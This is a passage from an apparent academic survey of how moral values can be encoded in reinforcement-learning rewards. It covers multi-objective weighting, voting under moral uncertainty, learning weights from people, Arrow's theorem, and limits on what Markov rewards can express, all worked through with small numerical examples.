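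Ethics shaping works worst for rare duties. If 3 out of 100 recorded drivers stop to help a stranded motorist, the method penalises an agent that stops half the time. With h(a) at 3%, the penalty is about 1.08cₙ, which is more than the drone's penalty for scattering the herd. With Wu and Lin's formula for h(a), it is about 138cₙ, because the recordings show 94 more drivers passing than stopping, which brings h(a) close to zero. The method can teach an agent to behave as well as most people, but it penalises the agent for behaving better. In an emergency that nobody has recorded, the method treats all actions as equally human and gives the agent no guidance.

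Unjust majorities are harder to correct, and a more sophisticated learner can do worse. Suppose most landlords in a city refuse tenants of a certain religion. Collecting varied data will not remove the pattern, because the landlords may have many different aims. Each refusal also costs a landlord rent, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner would treat as strong evidence of a norm. It would be correct, since the city does have such a norm. If neighbours shunned anyone who broke it, agents like those in the berry experiment would also learn to comply.

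A learner with up-to-date data will improve as norms improve, but *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes the difficulty of keeping up. Some researchers train agents on texts that illustrate social norms, such as children's stories, but stories from even ten years ago may contain norms that people have since abandoned. Robots that learned from them could help those norms persist. Giving more weight to recent data would help, but it would also make good norms easier to undo, and the learner would always follow reforms without ever contributing to them.

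People enforce some norms for no good reason, which raises the question of what distinguishes a moral norm. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes a distinction by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri between social norms, which people follow only if others who matter to them do the same or approve, and moral norms, which they often consider unconditional. Driving on the left is right only where others do it, but running over pedestrians would be wrong even if everyone did it. In a country where all drivers keep left and avoid pedestrians, recordings of traffic cannot show which rule depends on what others do. A learner would also need to know what people think about cases that have not occurred.

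People's comments on each other's behaviour could provide such evidence. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* asks whether conformity through social learning is enough to make a creature normative, and points out that by that standard fruit flies might be normative too. Female flies that watch others mate come to prefer males of the same colour as those they saw mating, which creates local traditions. The article also contrasts "I do not like your behavior" with "Your behavior is inappropriate". The second is a general claim, so others can dispute it and demand reasons for it. A learner that recorded such remarks would at least discover that some people in the city condemn the landlords. But if only one person in twenty condemned them, a learner that counted opinions equally would still judge the landlords' behaviour acceptable.

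## Combining several values, moral theories or people in one reward

A designer needs a rule for combining the values of one person who cares about both honesty and kindness, the views of several people who disagree, or moral theories that cannot all be correct. Two agents that learn from the same records and remarks can make different decisions if they use different rules. For example, an agent that ranks equal treatment above rent will side with rejected tenants, while one that counts every opinion equally may not.

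Researchers write these problems as multi-objective MDPs, which replace the single reward with a list of rewards, one for each value, theory or person. Each policy then has a list of returns, and these lists alone do not determine which policy is best. Vamplew et al. (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a single reward may be a poor fit when values or stakeholders conflict. Most methods still turn the list into one number at some point, because ordinary training requires a single reward.

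### Weighted sums, strict priority and the worst-off objective

Suppose the drone can choose among three routes, and the designer scores each route for the patient and for the herd.

| Route | Score for the patient | Score for the herd |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 1 |
| Partial detour | 4 | 4 |
| Full detour | 2 | 10 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If the patient's weight is w and the herd's is 1 − w, the full detour has the highest sum when w is below about 0.53, and the straight route does when w is above that. No weight gives the partial detour the highest sum, so a weighted sum can miss a compromise that many people would prefer.

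Strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it. If the patient ranks first, the drone flies straight, and would do so even if that route were only a hundredth of a point better for the patient and a thousand points worse for the herd.

Maximin means choosing the option whose lowest score on any objective is highest. Here that is the partial detour, with a lowest score of 4.

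If the designer measures the herd's welfare in units a tenth of the size, its scores become 10, 40 and 100. Strict priority still gives the same answer. The weighted sum favours the full detour until w reaches about 0.92. Maximin switches to the straight route, which passes over the herd, because the larger herd scores raise that route's lowest score to 10.

Weighted sums are also the easiest to train on. The weighted sum of the returns equals the return from the weighted sum of the rewards, so Q-learning works unchanged. Maximin lacks this property. If an agent earns 10 for the patient and 0 for the herd in one step, then 0 and 10 in the next, its lowest total is 10, but its lowest reward in each step is 0. The agent would have to track both totals to know which objective is behind.

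### A weight large enough for ethics

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, use a weighted sum to put ethics ahead of the agent's task. They add up three rewards:

R = R₀ + w(Rₙ + Rₑ)

R₀ is the reward for the task, Rₙ penalises breaches of a norm, Rₑ rewards praiseworthy actions, and w is the ethical weight. A policy is ethical if no other policy does better on either Rₙ or Rₑ. The designer wants the ethical policy that earns the most task reward.

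One example is the public civility game, in which rubbish blocks an agent's way and another agent is nearby. The agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every other step. It loses 10 if it throws the rubbish at the other agent and gains 10 if it pushes the rubbish into a bin. Three policies can be best, depending on the weighting w.

| What the agent does | Task return | Return from Rₙ | Return from Rₑ | Best when w is |
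|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Spares the other agent but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Compared with ignoring the bin, using it lowers the agent's task reward by 1.68 and raises its ethical reward by 2.4. Using the bin therefore gives a higher combined reward when the weight on the ethical reward is above 0.7 (1.68 / 2.4). With a weight just above 0.7, an agent trained by Q-learning took the rubbish to the bin.

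Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists for every finite problem in which an ethical policy is possible. Any unethical policy has a lower ethical return than the ethical one, so a large enough w outweighs any advantage the unethical policy has on the task. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, so the largest weight needed for any of them is enough for all. The algorithm finds this weight by calculating the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for some choice of weights.

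The theorem resolves conflicts between ethics and the task, but not conflicts within ethics, because it applies only when a single policy can maximise both Rₙ and Rₑ. If a drone could save a patient only by breaking a promise to the rangers, no such policy would exist and the theorem would not apply.

The weight also depends on the scale of the task rewards. Multiplying them by ten would raise the threshold in the civility game from 0.7 to 7. The weight depends on which states the designer considers, too. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the same algorithm to a simulation with a penalty for pushing people and a reward for rescuing them. The algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 when the agent always began in the same state, but 3.56 when the guarantee had to hold in every state. An agent with the lower weight could therefore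 behave ethically in every test from the usual starting state but unethically if something moved it to a different one.

### From one ethical objective to a ranking of values

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several values ranked in a strict order, and treats the agent's own task as one of these values, called "achievement". An earlier version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023), requires at least one other value to rank above achievement, on the principle that the end does not justify the means.

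The 2023 version proves that in a finite problem, suitable weights can reproduce any strict order. In one example, an agent chooses among four actions and ranks value 3 first, then value 1, then value 2.

| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Sum with weights 10, 1, 100 | Sum with weights 3, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5 | 4 | −1 | −46 | 15 |
| a₂ | 1 | −2 | 8 | 808 | 33 |
| a₃ | 4 | 3 | 8 | 843 | 47 |
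| a₄ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 253 | 26 |

Actions a₂ and a₃ tie on value 3, and a₃ scores higher on value 1. Action a₃ is also the best choice under both sets of weights. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer small weights because they assume the designer has to pay for the incentives.

They tested the method on a simulated car that has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. Safety ranked first, comfort second and achievement last. A car rewarded only for arriving had a task return of 10 and lost 27.5 points on safety and comfort together. The algorithm found a policy that lost nothing on either and had a task return of 6. Achievement had the largest weight despite ranking last, at 1 compared with 0.75 and 0.55 for the other two values. This can happen because the weights only need to give the desired policy a higher total reward than the alternatives in that environment,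 so they are a poor guide to how much each value matters.

The car in this example could reach its destination without any risk to pedestrians, but on a real road every journey carries some risk, and strict priority for safety would keep the car parked. Suppose driving earns 10 more than parking and has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident with a penalty of 10. A weighted sum would keep the car parked only if the weight on safety exceeded a million. Most people accept such risks, which suggests that they do not rank safety strictly above everything else.

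According to the 2026 article, the car's behaviour changes with the order of the values, so someone still has to choose the order. The method also takes much longer to compute as values are added. In the 2023 tests, which used grids with one dimension per value and seven positions per dimension, the calculation took about 6 seconds for four values, 12 minutes for six and nearly five hours for seven. Almost all settings with more than seven values took over ten hours. Calculating the convex hull accounted for nearly all of this time.

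### Uncertainty between moral theories

A designer may be unsure which moral theory is right, and not just how to rank values within one. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory i a credence Cᵢ, the probability that it is correct, and a function Wᵢ that scores actions as a reward function would. The simplest way to combine the theories is to weight them by credence:

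R(s, a, s′) = Σ Cᵢ Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

Suppose a care robot can keep a patient's secret or tell the family. Theory 1, with a credence of 0.6, favours keeping the secret. Theory 2, with a credence of 0.4, favours telling.

| Action | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with theory 2 multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tell the family | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |

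The robot keeps the secret under the original numbers but tells the family after the multiplication, as it would with any factor above 1.5. Nothing moral has changed, because multiplying all of a theory's rewards by the same positive number preserves its preferences and best policies, and the robot's credences are the same.

If both theories used the same scale, a factor of ten could mean that ten times as much was at stake under theory 2, and the reversal would be reasonable. Cake or Death assumes such a scale, but there is no agreed way to convert between the rewards of utilitarianism, which judges actions by the welfare they produce, and those of deontological theories, which judge actions by rules. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory to have influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the size of its rewards. They call this "proportional say" and test two voting systems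 designed to achieve it.

In Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program and the same budget of votes for an episode. At each step, the programs vote for or against the available actions. Their votes are weighted by the credence in each theory, and the agent takes the action with the largest total. Each program learns to use its limited votes in the way that best serves its theory.

Variance voting leaves no room for tactics. The agent calculates Qᵢ(s, a), the return according to theory i from taking action a and then following the compromise policy. It takes the action with the highest value of

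Σ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the actions in state s, and σᵢ measures how much Qᵢ typically differs from that average in the states the agent visits. In the care robot's case, each theory's scores become +1 and −1, with or without the factor of ten. Keeping the secret then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the robot keeps it either way.

Ecoffet and Lehman compared the systems on trolley problems in small grids. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch that diverts it. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only people the agent harms by acting.

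| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley onto one person, or do nothing | The theory with the higher credence wins, whatever X is | A larger X makes diverting more likely |
| As a third option, push a large man onto the track | Almost never chooses the compromise | Chooses the compromise when the credences are similar |
| As a third option, cause a disaster that both theories reject | The extra option makes no difference | The extra option can change the choice |

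In the first test, the stakes did not affect the result of Nash voting because neither program had a reason to save votes. When the agent faced two trolley problems and the programs had a single budget of votes for both, they did not know the stakes of the second problem. They therefore saved some votes in low-stakes cases, and the result depended more on X.

In the second test, the side track holds two people. Utilitarianism scores pushing the man at −1, diverting at −2 and doing nothing at −X. Deontology scores them at −4, −1 and 0. Diverting is a compromise that scores one point below the best option under each theory. If X is 10 and the agent faces only this situation, the agent diverts under the variance voting formula whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.23 and 0.88. Nash voting did occasionally reach the compromise when each program was trained without information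 about which theory it would face, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem.

The third test exposes a fault in variance voting. The disaster scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so it is never the best option under either theory. But including it greatly increases σ for utilitarianism, which makes the difference between one death and X deaths relatively small. With X again set to 10, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism diverts the trolley when the disaster is not an option. Adding the disaster raises the credence required to about 0.77, so the same agent lets ten people die. A designer could delete options that every theory rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend this to less obvious cases.

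Variance voting also makes a theory's influence depend on the agent's surroundings. If σ is calculated from many emergencies with hundreds of lives at stake, the utilitarian vote will be weak in a case with two lives at stake. Two agents with identical credences, one in a quiet town and one in a disaster zone, could then treat the same case differently.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking the credences from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people concerned. But a survey measures how many people hold a theory, not how likely it is to be true.

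### Learning the weights from people

A designer can try to learn the weights instead of choosing them. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) do this in two stages. Their agent first learns a separate reward function from each of several experts who follow different norms. A person then compares pairs of the agent's behaviours and picks the better one, and the agent updates a probability distribution over the possible weights after each choice. The researchers tested the method on a simulated delivery task and a simulated emergency, both with conflicting norms.

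To illustrate the second stage, suppose the weight on helping people is either 0.8 or 0.2, with the rest on delivering parcels, and the agent considers these equally likely. One behaviour helps three people and delivers one parcel, while the other helps one person and delivers three parcels. Their weighted sums are 2.6 and 1.4 if the weight is 0.8, and the reverse if it is 0.2. Under the noisy-choice model with β at 1, a person who prefers the first behaviour raises the probability of the higher weight from 50% to about 77%, and a second such answer raises it to about 92%. Comparing two behaviours that each help two people and deliver two parcels would give no information about the weight, so the agent needs to select pairs for which the likely weights predict different answers.

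Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also separate what a value means from how much someone cares about it. They learn a reward for each value from comparisons of how much better one course of action is than another. They then use IRL to infer a person's weights on these values from their behaviour.

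In their first simulation, a firefighter in a burning high-rise must balance professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, with "proximity", which means saving as many lives as possible. The building has 1,200 possible states. The method learned rewards from 10,000 comparisons, and these rewards ranked pairs of action sequences correctly more than 98% of the time. It then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters almost exactly. For example, it estimated true weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800.

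The second simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned policies chose the same routes as the simulated drivers, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong.

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

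This driver doesn't care about sustainability, but the learner inferred that they do. Fast roads in the simulation also save fuel, so drivers who want to save time and drivers who want to save fuel make similar choices. As with other gaps in IRL, the mistake would matter only if the environment changed, for example if a new motorway broke the link between speed and fuel savings.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also warn that weights mean little without their units. In their example, a traveller considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted sums are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the traveller takes the slower motorway. If the efficiency scores were ten times larger, the sums would be −38 and −43.2, and the traveller would drive through the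 city. Learning someone's weights therefore reveals nothing about their priorities unless the units are fixed.

All the people in these simulations were artificial, and they chose using the kind of weighted sum that the method assumes. The method also assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value and disagrees only about its importance. That is plausible for travel time but less so for fairness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal share of the work.

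### When people disagree

Suppose a hospital robot has one dose of a medicine, and three nurses rank the patients who might receive it.

| Nurse | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Youngest | Sickest | Longest wait |
| B | Sickest | Longest wait | Youngest |
| C | Longest wait | Youngest | Sickest |

Two nurses out of three prefer the youngest patient to the sickest, two prefer the sickest to the one who has waited longest, and two prefer the one who has waited longest to the youngest. No reward function can express all three majority preferences, because the first two require a higher number for the youngest patient than for the one who has waited longest, and the third requires the reverse.

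The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers procedures that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. It assumes that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too (the Pareto condition), and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). The only procedures that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular person's strict preferences.

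The theorem applies to moral theories as well as nurses. Variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition but violates independence, as the disaster option showed. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies independence but violates the Pareto condition, though they have no proof. They conclude that designers will have to choose which violation they can tolerate in a given setting.

One reply to Arrow is to collect more than rankings. The nurses could score each patient from 0 to 10:

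| Nurse | Youngest | Sickest | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 12 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the sickest patient now wins clearly. Adding up scores satisfies Arrow's conditions if the scores mean the same thing for everyone. But if nurse C used a scale from 0 to 100 and gave 60, 50 and 100, the totals would be 70, 69 and 102, and the patient who had waited longest would win. Making everyone use the same range prevents this, but it assumes that nobody has more at stake than anyone else. And if the nurses stretch their scores to fill the range, adding a terrible option will push the other options' scores closer together, as it did in the trolley problem.

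Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that a common scale may be difficult, but not impossible, to find. Researchers could ask experts for comparable scores, or ask them what to do in cases of moral uncertainty and infer the scale from their answers. The scale would then be a human judgement that others could inspect and dispute.

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) draws on a different set of theorems, from population ethics. These start from judgements about populations that seem hard to reject and prove that no consistent ranking satisfies them all. They already assume that we can compare how good people's lives are, so they still hold even with better information about preferences.

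The philosopher Derek Parfit's "mere addition paradox" starts with a million people who each have a welfare of 100. Adding another million people with a welfare of 10, whose lives are worth living, harms nobody and does not seem to make things worse. Giving all two million a welfare of 60 then seems better, because the total is higher and the distribution is equal. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If these comparisons are transitive, this population is better than the original million, which most people find hard to accept. Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved versions with weaker assumptions.

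Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. He proposes uncertain objectives instead, where a system could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or assign probabilities to several complete rankings. He proves that the impossibility theorems then become lower bounds on uncertainty. Suppose three judgements form a circle like the nurses' majorities. Every complete ranking violates at least one of them, so however the system assigns its probabilities, at least one judgement has at least a one-in-three chance of being violated.

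This proposal represents moral doubt more accurately than a single ranking does, but the system still has to act. If it gives each ranking numerical scores and maximises the average, it has a single objective again, along with the problem of scale. The uncertainty makes a difference only if the system responds to it differently, such as by leaving the decision to people when the rankings conflict. Waiting for people to decide can itself cause harm when delay is dangerous, as it would be for the patient in cardiac arrest.

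Another reply is to look for a fair procedure instead of a formula that satisfies every condition. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that alignment is mainly a matter of governance. In this view, institutions have to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and the people it affects must be able to contest those decisions. In the paper's example of predictive policing, the communities most affected by biased arrest data have the least power to correct the system. A weighted sum of the police's and developers' preferences would leave those communities out, whatever the weights.

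Arrow's theorem applies to any vote on complete rankings, so a procedure cannot avoid it. But people accept many decisions they voted against if they had a hearing and can reopen the question later. Their acceptance is a reason to obey the result even if it is not the correct moral ranking. The procedure does need rules about who may take part, and animals such as the antelope are unable to participate.

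Some disagreements do not need a group decision, because each user can have a separate reward. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a chat system that helps people without technical training define a value for an agent. The system groups more than 1,000 recorded behaviours by similarity, shows the user a typical one from each group, and asks whether it fits the value. A language model then guesses the user's reasons and suggests others they might have overlooked. The system asks further questions about behaviours it is unsure of, then produces a reward model for that user.

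In one study, 21 people defined respectful behaviour for an agent that picks apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner. In another, nine people made ethical decisions for self-driving cars. The participants' definitions varied widely, and the system captured them significantly more accurately than the baseline systems did. The variation is evidence that people differ in what they mean by a value as well as in how much weight they give it, although 30 people are too few to show how common each definition is.

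Blair and colleagues also see personal reward models as a foundation for collective decisions, because they let a designer see whose views a compromise overrides. Averaging everyone's feedback at the start hides this. Separate rewards work best when an agent's behaviour affects only its user. The orchard example is already harder, because a user who sees nothing disrespectful in taking a neighbour's apples would get an agent that takes them, even though the neighbour had no part in defining its reward.

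## Whether a reward function can represent moral values

The neighbour in the orchard can object that they own the apples. That claim depends on past events, such as a purchase or an inheritance, and it holds even if the user would enjoy the apples more. Researchers who learn or combine moral rewards assume that some reward function could represent such a claim, even if no one has found one.

### The reward hypothesis

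Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed a general version of this assumption in 2004, called the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which goals the hypothesis is true of.

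They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of what the agent has observed and done, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. They also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The last column of the table lists moral views that seem to break each condition.

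| Condition | What it requires | A view that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy are sometimes impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The majority preferences of the three nurses |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of C to both A and B does not change which is better | A limit on the total risk |
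| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | An absolute prohibition |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before A and B can shrink the difference between them but never reverse it | A duty to keep promises |

The first four conditions come from the economic theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function u over whole histories. The fifth lets the designer break that utility into rewards for single steps:

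u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is one step, h is the history that follows it, and t·h is the two together. The discount factor γ(t) may differ from step to step.

The promise to the park rangers is an example of what the fifth condition rules out. With a penalty of 10 for scattering the herd, the operator prefers the straight route if there is no promise, but prefers the detour after promising the rangers to spare the herd. Under the equation, the difference between the routes after the promise equals γ(t) times the difference without it. Since γ(t) is never negative, no choice of rewards lets the promise reverse the preference.

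Limits on risk can break independence. Suppose the rangers accept at most a 10% risk of scattering the herd. The detour is worth 40 and carries no risk, while the straight route is worth 70 and carries a 20% risk, so the operator must choose the detour. Now suppose the operator first tosses a coin and grounds the drone on heads. The overall risk of the straight route falls to 10%, which is within the limit, and its expected value of 35 exceeds the detour's 20. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A defender of the reward hypothesis could reply that the limit is at fault, because once the drone has taken off, the straight route carries the same 20% risk to the herd with or without the coin toss.

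Continuity is harder to reconcile with some moral theories. If killing is absolutely forbidden, no gamble between a successful delivery and a killing can be as good as staying at home, however small the chance of the killing. Few people take this view of ordinary risks, but many hold something like it about deliberate killing.

### Treating two people alike

In earlier work, David Abel proposed treating the moral reward as a hidden fact. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. They found such tasks whether the designer specified a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories.

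Suppose a library robot deals in turn with two readers whose books are equally late. It may waive both fines or charge both, but treating the readers differently would be unfair. Let w₁ and w₂ be the rewards for waiving the first and second fines, and f₁ and f₂ the rewards for charging them.

| Policy | Fair? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waive both fines | Yes | w₁ + w₂ |
| Charge both fines | Yes | f₁ + f₂ |
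| Waive the first, charge the second | No | w₁ + f₂ |
| Charge the first, waive the second | No | f₁ + w₂ |

The total rewards of the two fair policies add up to the same amount as those of the two unfair policies. If both fair policies are optimal with a total of 10, neither unfair policy can exceed 10, but together they must come to 20, so each also scores 10. For the same reason, the designer cannot even make both fair policies score higher than both unfair ones. This remains true if the second decision's reward is discounted.

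Abel and colleagues swap the labels in one state in their version, so the agent must choose a different action in each of two states. They also mention a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth condition. Whether the robot should charge the second reader depends on what it did to the first, and a Markov reward does not depend on that.

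For a small, fully known environment, an algorithm can quickly find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under almost all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not moral codes, so we cannot infer from these shares how often real moral views would lack a reward function. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

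Their remaining example involves a state the agent never reaches. Two security robots behave identically, but one would take a bribe if offered. If nobody offers one, both robots earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies that lead to the same histories are equally good. Someone who judges character as well as conduct, as virtue ethicists do, would reject that assumption.

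### Rankings, risks and freedoms

Whether a reward "expresses" a task depends on how much the designer requires of it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a suitable reward always exists if the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal and that policy always takes the same action in the same state. The reward can be 1 for following the policy and 0 for departing from it. But the designer would need to know the right action in every state beforehand, so the agent wouldn't need to work it out.

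Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. By this standard, the only way to combine several objectives in one Markov reward is a weighted sum. Such a reward cannot represent strict priority or maximin, except in trivial cases. This is consistent with the proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that suitable weights can reproduce a strict order of values, because their weights only have to rank the right policy highest. An agent that stops training early could still end up with a policy that the weights rank too highly.

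Risk aversion is also hard to represent with a reward function. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 points with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second averages 5.5, but a designer might well prefer the first if the points stood for lives saved. Economists would model this preference with a utility that grows more slowly as the total rises, such as the square root. The safe policy then has an average utility of about 2.2, and the risky one about 1.7. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can make the total equal this kind of utility for every conceivable history. A designer who knows the environment in detail can sometimes construct a reward that works there, but it may fail elsewhere.

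Their third result bears on rights. Suppose a patient in a care home has a right to leave the room. A robot that locks the door infringes this right even if the patient sleeps through the night. The infringement depends on what the patient could have done, but an ordinary reward depends only on what happens. Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal, and give the example of an agent that must always be *able* to return to its starting point. In any one building, a designer could list every state from which the patient cannot leave and attach a penalty to each. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function can express the requirement for all buildings.

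Using several rewards at once removes some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some list of Markov rewards can characterise any set of acceptable policies, provided the policies do not choose at random. In the library, one reward could give 1 for waiving the first fine and −1 for waiving the second, and another could do the opposite. The fair policies score 0 on both, while each unfair policy scores −1 on one of them. The robot then has to keep both scores at zero or above instead of maximising a total.

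### Adding the past to the state

The standard fix is to record the relevant part of the past in the state. The library robot needs two versions of the state in which it makes its second decision, one for having waived the first fine and one for having charged it, with a penalty for unequal treatment in each. The drone needs a marker that shows whether a promise is in force. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of b on top of the penalty of 10, the return is 61 − b for the straight route and about 38.5 for the detour, so the drone takes the detour whenever b is above about 22.5.

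One marker doubles the number of states, so twenty independent markers multiply it by about a million, and the agent may have to learn separately how to act in each combination. The most general fix is to let the reward depend on the whole history. Any preferences that meet the first four conditions then have a reward function, because the designer can define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history so far. But with ten possible combinations of observation and action at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories after 20 steps. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

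*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests more compact tools. One is temporal logic, in which a designer can write rules about the order of events. Another is the reward machine, a small diagram of stages in which the reward changes as the agent moves from one stage to the next. These tools stay compact if the designer knows which past events matter.

That condition reintroduces the moral difficulty, because someone has to decide which remarks count as promises, whether a promise still binds if the rangers obtained it by a threat, and what releases the operator from it. The repair lets the designer record the answers but doesn't help the designer find them.

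The repaired reward also treats a broken promise as a penalty to be weighed against other rewards. With b at 20, the drone breaks its promise because the faster delivery earns more points than the broken promise loses. A larger b prevents this, but an agent that loses 50 points for each broken promise will break one today to avoid breaking two tomorrow, and it has a reason never to promise anything. If the designer gives points for keeping promises instead, the agent has a reason to make as many trivial ones as it can. People who take promises seriously regard a promise as a reason to do what they promised, and have no general aim of increasing the number of promises kept. Nor do most people treat respect for rights as a total to maximize. They think it wrong to kill one patient to supply organs for five others, even though five deaths are worse than one.

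Intentions are harder to account for by adding information to the state. If one pilot goes around the herd to spare it and another does so to catch a better wind, both pass through the same states and take the same actions, so a reward function based on states and actions gives them the same reward. For a robot, the designer could add a record of its internal calculations to the state and reward it for having the right ones. But the reward would then give the robot a further motive for its good intentions, and on many accounts of morality that is the wrong motive. This objection matters less to a designer who only wants good conduct than to one who hopes to build a moral agent.

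### Values without a common scale

A longer memory does not help when preferences are incomplete, meaning that a person neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better, in which case a reward function would have to assign them equal value. But if they really were equal, a small improvement to one should make the person prefer it, and a slightly larger flat in the secure country probably would not. Philosophers call values that people cannot weigh on one scale incommensurable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way.

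The usual defence is that a rational agent would not have such gaps. Suppose the person has a place in the secure country with the larger flat. They have no preference against the democracy, so they swap. They also have no preference against the secure country with the smaller flat, so they swap again. They now have something worse than what they started with, and a trader could do this to them again. Johan Gustafsson has used such arguments to defend all the conditions on which expected utility rests.

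Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, that the person needs only one extra rule, which is never to accept an option worse than one they have already turned down. The person who has given up the larger flat then refuses the smaller one, and the trader makes nothing. The rule works, but it makes choices depend on past offers, so the agent needs a memory as well as preferences. If the reply succeeds, rationality does not require a utility function, and designers cannot defend a single moral reward by saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent would end up with a utility function.

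An agent with gaps in its preferences can leave the choice to people, as can a system with Eckersley's uncertain objectives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have an assistant do this. If there is no time to ask, the agent could take any option that is not worse than another. Settling the choice with a reward function that uses an invented exchange rate would be at least as arbitrary, and the invention would be harder to notice.

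When people buy groceries, plan a journey or check homework, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and a reward function can represent the result as a number. Problems begin when a system uses those numbers in situations where people would refuse to make the trade.

### From preferences to roles

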